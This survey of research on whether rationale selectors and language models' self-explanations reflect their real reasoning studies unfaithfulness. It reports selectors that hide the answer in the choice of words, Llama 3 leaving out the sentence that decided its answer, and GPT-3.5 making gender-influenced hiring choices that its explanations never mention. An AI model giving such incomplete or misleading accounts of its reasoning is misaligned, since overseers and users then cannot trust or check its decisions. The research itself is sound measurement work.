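Their counterexample starts with an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. A selector runs this classifier, then gives a predictor the first word if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to recover the answer from the number of words. Its prediction depends entirely on the selection, but the selected words explain nothing, because the classifier inside the selector has already determined the answer.

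A more elaborate version would be hard for people to detect. The selector could show the three most positive words when the classifier's answer is positive and the three most negative words when it is negative. These words would look sensible and might overlap well with human marks. A single network could learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, so there would be no separate classifier to find. Requiring the selection to include all the useful evidence would not solve the problem, because the selector could add a code to that evidence and the predictor could use the code instead.

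Zheng and colleagues compare the selected features to the numbers that the last layer of an image classifier receives. The last layer computes the prediction from these numbers alone, but people don't accept the numbers as an explanation because they don't understand how the earlier layers produced them. By the same argument, selected features explain a prediction only if people also understand how the selector chose them.

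In one study, researchers trained two rationale models on film reviews and replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 of the replacements and found that 91 kept the same sentiment, and that the words the model had originally selected still supported the prediction in all 91. Among replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged, the selection changed 33.5% of the time for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the first model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

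Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would give about 40.

In the experiments, the selectors were hard to predict, but this doesn't establish that either one used a hidden code. A review often contains several phrases that are each enough to support the same answer, so a selector could switch between them without encoding anything. The counterexample is stronger evidence for the main claim because it proves that restricting what the predictor sees is not enough to make the selection an explanation.

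### When agreement is useful evidence

Agreement with human judgement is stronger evidence for a feature selection method if there is independent evidence that the model uses the features people use. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) notes that comparisons with data marked by people usually assume that accurate models do so. It also cites a recommendation to test only predictions that are correct and confident. This excludes obvious errors but not shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be both correct and confident.

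The assumption is much safer when only the marked region carries information about the label. In one version of Dembinsky and colleagues' dataset, the backgrounds are unrelated to the clothing. An accurate network must use the clothing, so an explanation that shows mostly background is probably wrong. One that shows only a sleeve may still be right, since the network may not use the rest. Precision is therefore more informative than recall here.

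Human marks are also a more natural reference when the aim is to explain the data. Liu and colleagues say they want to explain the link between a text and its correct label, rather than a particular model's output. People can usually tell which sentence of a beer review describes the smell, so their marks are a reasonable guide to that link.

But the data may contain patterns that people would not mark. *Learn from A Rationalist* argues that a selector should find whatever is predictive in its training data, which in the cancer example includes the hospital's name. Human marks also can't help when the purpose is discovery. For example, nobody can mark in advance which genes predict a patient's response to a new drug.

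## Tests of the features that language models name as their reasons

A language model can make a prediction and then name the parts of its input that mattered, so it acts as both predictor and selector. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning. Researchers test for such a mismatch by changing the named features, or by keeping them and varying the rest of the input, and then running the model again.

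### Llama 3 and the sentence that reverses a review

In 2024, Puli and colleagues ran an early test on Meta's language model Llama 3. They used short reviews that gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended in one of two ways. "That is it" left the adjectives in place, while "oh wait, reverse the adjectives" swapped them. The ending was therefore a switch feature, because it determined which adjective applied to the film. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words important to it, and instructed it to include every word on which it had based its selection.

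For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it", Llama 3 selected only "hollow", but with the other ending it selected "resplendent". Only the ending had changed, so the model must have used it to choose the adjective. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the ending.

The researchers scored the five most common selections with STRIPE-X, which penalises encoding. The score was −2.78, and anything below −0.69 indicates encoding. If the two endings are equally common, and positive and negative adjectives are too, the reviews have the same structure as the noise-free three-bit example. A selection that always omitted the ending would then score about −4.6 with perfect estimates.

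The test covered one model, which is now old, and one sentence pattern, so the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models. The test does show that telling a model to list everything it used may not be enough. Puli and colleagues suggest that better explanations may require an extensive search over prompts, or further training guided by STRIPE-X.

### Sufficiency depends on the possible inputs

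The researchers wrote these reviews, so they decided how often each ending occurred. If every review had ended with "That is it", the word "hollow" would have been a sufficient explanation.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) proved a general version of this point in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. If a model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, if two inputs fit the same explanation but produce different outputs, the explanation predicts the output perfectly when only one of them occurs, but not when both do.

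The sufficiency measure from Dasgupta and colleagues already depended on a chosen distribution. It also required a way to check whether an explanation applies to any given input. This is easy for selected words, since another review either has the same words in the same places or does not. It is much harder for free text, such as a paragraph of reasoning about a patient's risk. Nguyen and colleagues extended the definition to any explanation $e$ of an input $x$:

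$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')\,p(x' \mid e).$$

The left-hand side is the model's distribution over outputs for the actual input. The right-hand side is the average of the model's output distributions for other inputs $x'$ that could have the same explanation. When the explanation is a fixed set of selected features, these inputs share the values of those features, as in the formal goal of instance-wise selection.

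For free text, someone has to decide which inputs could have the same explanation and how likely each one is. Nguyen and colleagues leave this to the model itself:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. A second prompt asks it to explain the answer.
3. A third prompt gives it the explanation and asks for alternative inputs that fit.
4. The model answers each alternative, using the original task prompt.
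5. The researchers compare the new distribution of outputs with the original one.

An explanation is self-consistently sufficient if the two distributions match, and an information-theoretic score called SCSuff measures this. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives high debt as its reason. It then writes ten applications with high debt and approves four of them. Judging by the applications the model wrote, high debt was not enough to explain the refusal.

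Other tests require researchers to guess what the model might leave out of its explanation. For example, a researcher may add a hint to a question, such as "Suggested answer is (A)", then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. SCSuff doesn't require such a guess, and its results matched those of the targeted tests where both were possible.

Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models chose the alternative inputs themselves. Sufficiency scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its outputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described the scores as uncorrelated with these factors. The researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activations at the final token, which may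 offer a way to detect insufficient explanations.

A good SCSuff score is weaker evidence than a bad one. If every application the model writes includes missed payments as well as high debt, an explanation that mentions only the debt can pass. "The applicant is a bad risk" would probably pass too, even though it names no feature, because the model would write weak applications and then refuse them. Like EVAL-X, SCSuff can't distinguish annual from monthly salary if the two figures agree in every alternative, so it tests predictive sufficiency, not explanatory sufficiency. A bad score is not conclusive either, since the model may have written alternatives that don't fit its explanation.

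*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) uses "sufficiency" in a different sense, to mean an explanation's ability to justify the correct answer. An explanation can justify the correct answer without including the features that led the model to its answer.

### Changing and keeping the named factors

When a model picks its reasons from a fixed list, researchers can test each one directly. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues did this in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) for two tasks related to their work at the bank BNY. In the first, a model read a synthetic client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's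 safety rules) or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 inputs, and the model had to rank the three factors that most influenced its output.

For a factor $f$ and an original output $y$, the researchers estimated two scores from three runs each:

$$\mathrm{PN}(f) = \Pr\big(M(x_{-f}) \neq y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS}(f) = \Pr\big(M(x_{+f}) = y\big).$$

The necessity score, PN, is how often the model $M$ changes its output when only $f$ changes. For client profiles, the researchers replaced the factor's value with the valid value most different from it, such as the opposite end of an income scale. For prompts, they deleted the passage. The sufficiency score, PS, is how often the output stays the same when $f$ is kept and the other factors are removed. For client profiles, they replaced the other 17 features with "[UNKNOWN]", and for prompts, they deleted the other risky passages.

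The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's stated order and each score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a random order would average 0.

| Model | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
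| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A model would average 0.35 if 35% of its rankings were perfect and the rest were random. The eight rows cover only five models because four rows are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

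The models also left out influential factors. In 57.6% of responses in the advisor task, at least one unnamed factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest named one, and the figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. Avoiding such omissions is much harder in the advisor task. If no scores are tied, a random choice of three factors from 18 has a 1 in 816 chance of matching the top three, compared with 1 in 4 when a risk-task prompt has four risky passages. The models therefore did far better than chance on the advisor task, despite their frequent omissions.

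More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 avoid such omissions. The share of advisor responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. In the risk task, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

The models were much better at naming factors that mattered across all clients than at explaining individual recommendations. Across the 18 client features, the correlation between how often models named a feature and its average necessity was 0.90. A model could achieve this correlation by naming financial goals, age and investible assets for most clients, because these usually matter. In the risk task, models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the rating.

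Pawar and colleagues scored each factor separately, so they never tested whether the three named factors were sufficient together. In the Llama 3 reviews, the adjective and the ending together determine the sentiment, but neither is enough by itself. Necessity scores miss factors that can substitute for each other, as in the either-or model. If two passages would each justify a risk rating of 5, both appear unnecessary.

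The necessity scores also depend on the replacement. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing the top-ranked risk with a different kind of risk changed the rating 71% of the time, while replacing it with another example of the same risk changed the rating 31% of the time. Same-risk replacements changed the rating about as often for the second and third factors. Some of these changes may reflect a difference in severity, but others may be reactions to wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that tests of faithfulness rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

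Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, avoided altering individual inputs in their main test. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices for each model and theme. The regression gives each attribute a weight $\beta_f$, and the attribute's contribution to a choice is

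$$C_f = \beta_f\,(x_f^A - x_f^B),$$

where $x_f^A$ and $x_f^B$ are the two options' levels. The attribute that most favours the predicted option counts as the driver of the choice.

The regression predicted the models' choices on new problems 80.4% of the time, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy. When the researchers replaced one drug attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named the irrelevant attribute.

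Part of the gap between 80% and 61% comes from the regression. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours that option, so a model cannot match the driver by naming an attribute that favours its own choice. If models always name an attribute that favours their own choice, agreement cannot exceed 80.4%, and they match the driver in about three-quarters of the cases where the regression predicts correctly. The regression is also only an approximation, because it adds up separate effects and cannot represent a switch feature.

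### Why incomplete explanations can still help prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without. The measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

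$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. But for about 5% to 15% of explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

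The Llama 3 reviews show how an explanation can omit the decisive switch feature and still help an observer predict the model's answers. Suppose the observer is told that the model called the review of the "hollow" film negative and named only that word. The observer then has to predict the answer after three separate edits: a negative adjective for the day, a positive adjective for the film, and the ending that reverses them. An observer who assumes that only the film's adjective matters gets the first two right and the third wrong. If guessing without the explanation is right half the time, accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, for an NSG of 33%, which is close to the best result in the study.

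The two findings are therefore compatible. NSG measures improvement over having no explanation, and even the best explanations in the study achieved just over a third of the possible improvement. An explanation is sufficient only if it accounts for the output across all the inputs that fit it. Both measures depend on the choice of inputs. In the review example, the observer would always be right if no edit changed the ending and always wrong if every edit did. Mayne and colleagues used real records close to the original case, while SCSuff uses whatever alternatives the model treats as consistent with its explanation.

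A gain in prediction also doesn't show that the explanation came from the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of it may come from any sensible account of why a model would give that answer. The models' own explanations still had a small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

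The effect of model size also depends on the test. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a model edits an input, such as a résumé, to reverse its own decision, then judges the edited version in a new session. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a similar test and found that larger models were consistently better at changing their own predictions. NSG rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but had no clear trend among proprietary ones, and SCSuff was only weakly related to size. A model can get better at finding one change that reverses its answer without getting better at listing everything the answer depends on.

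Explanations can also make a model's answers harder to predict when they omit something that strongly influences those answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept affects a model's answers with how often its explanations mention that concept. In a hiring example, GPT-3.5 chose the woman for a nursing job in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

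Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call such explanations incomplete, and call an explanation unsound if it cites factors that had no influence. They measured NSG on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. NSG was −8% for a Qwen model, which is not clearly different from zero, and −19% for a Gemma model. They chose these questions because the hint had worked, so the results are weak evidence of how often explanations mislead in ordinary use.

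Their remedy changes the answer instead of the explanation. A second language model deletes the parts of the input that the explanation did not credit, and the original model then answers the shortened input. This raised NSG to 21% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma. It works well when the feature omitted from the explanation should not have mattered, as with a hint or a candidate's gender. If that feature is a legitimate switch, deleting it can remove information the model needs. For a Llama 3 review that ends by reversing the adjectives, the method would keep "resplendent" and delete the sentence that applies it to the film.
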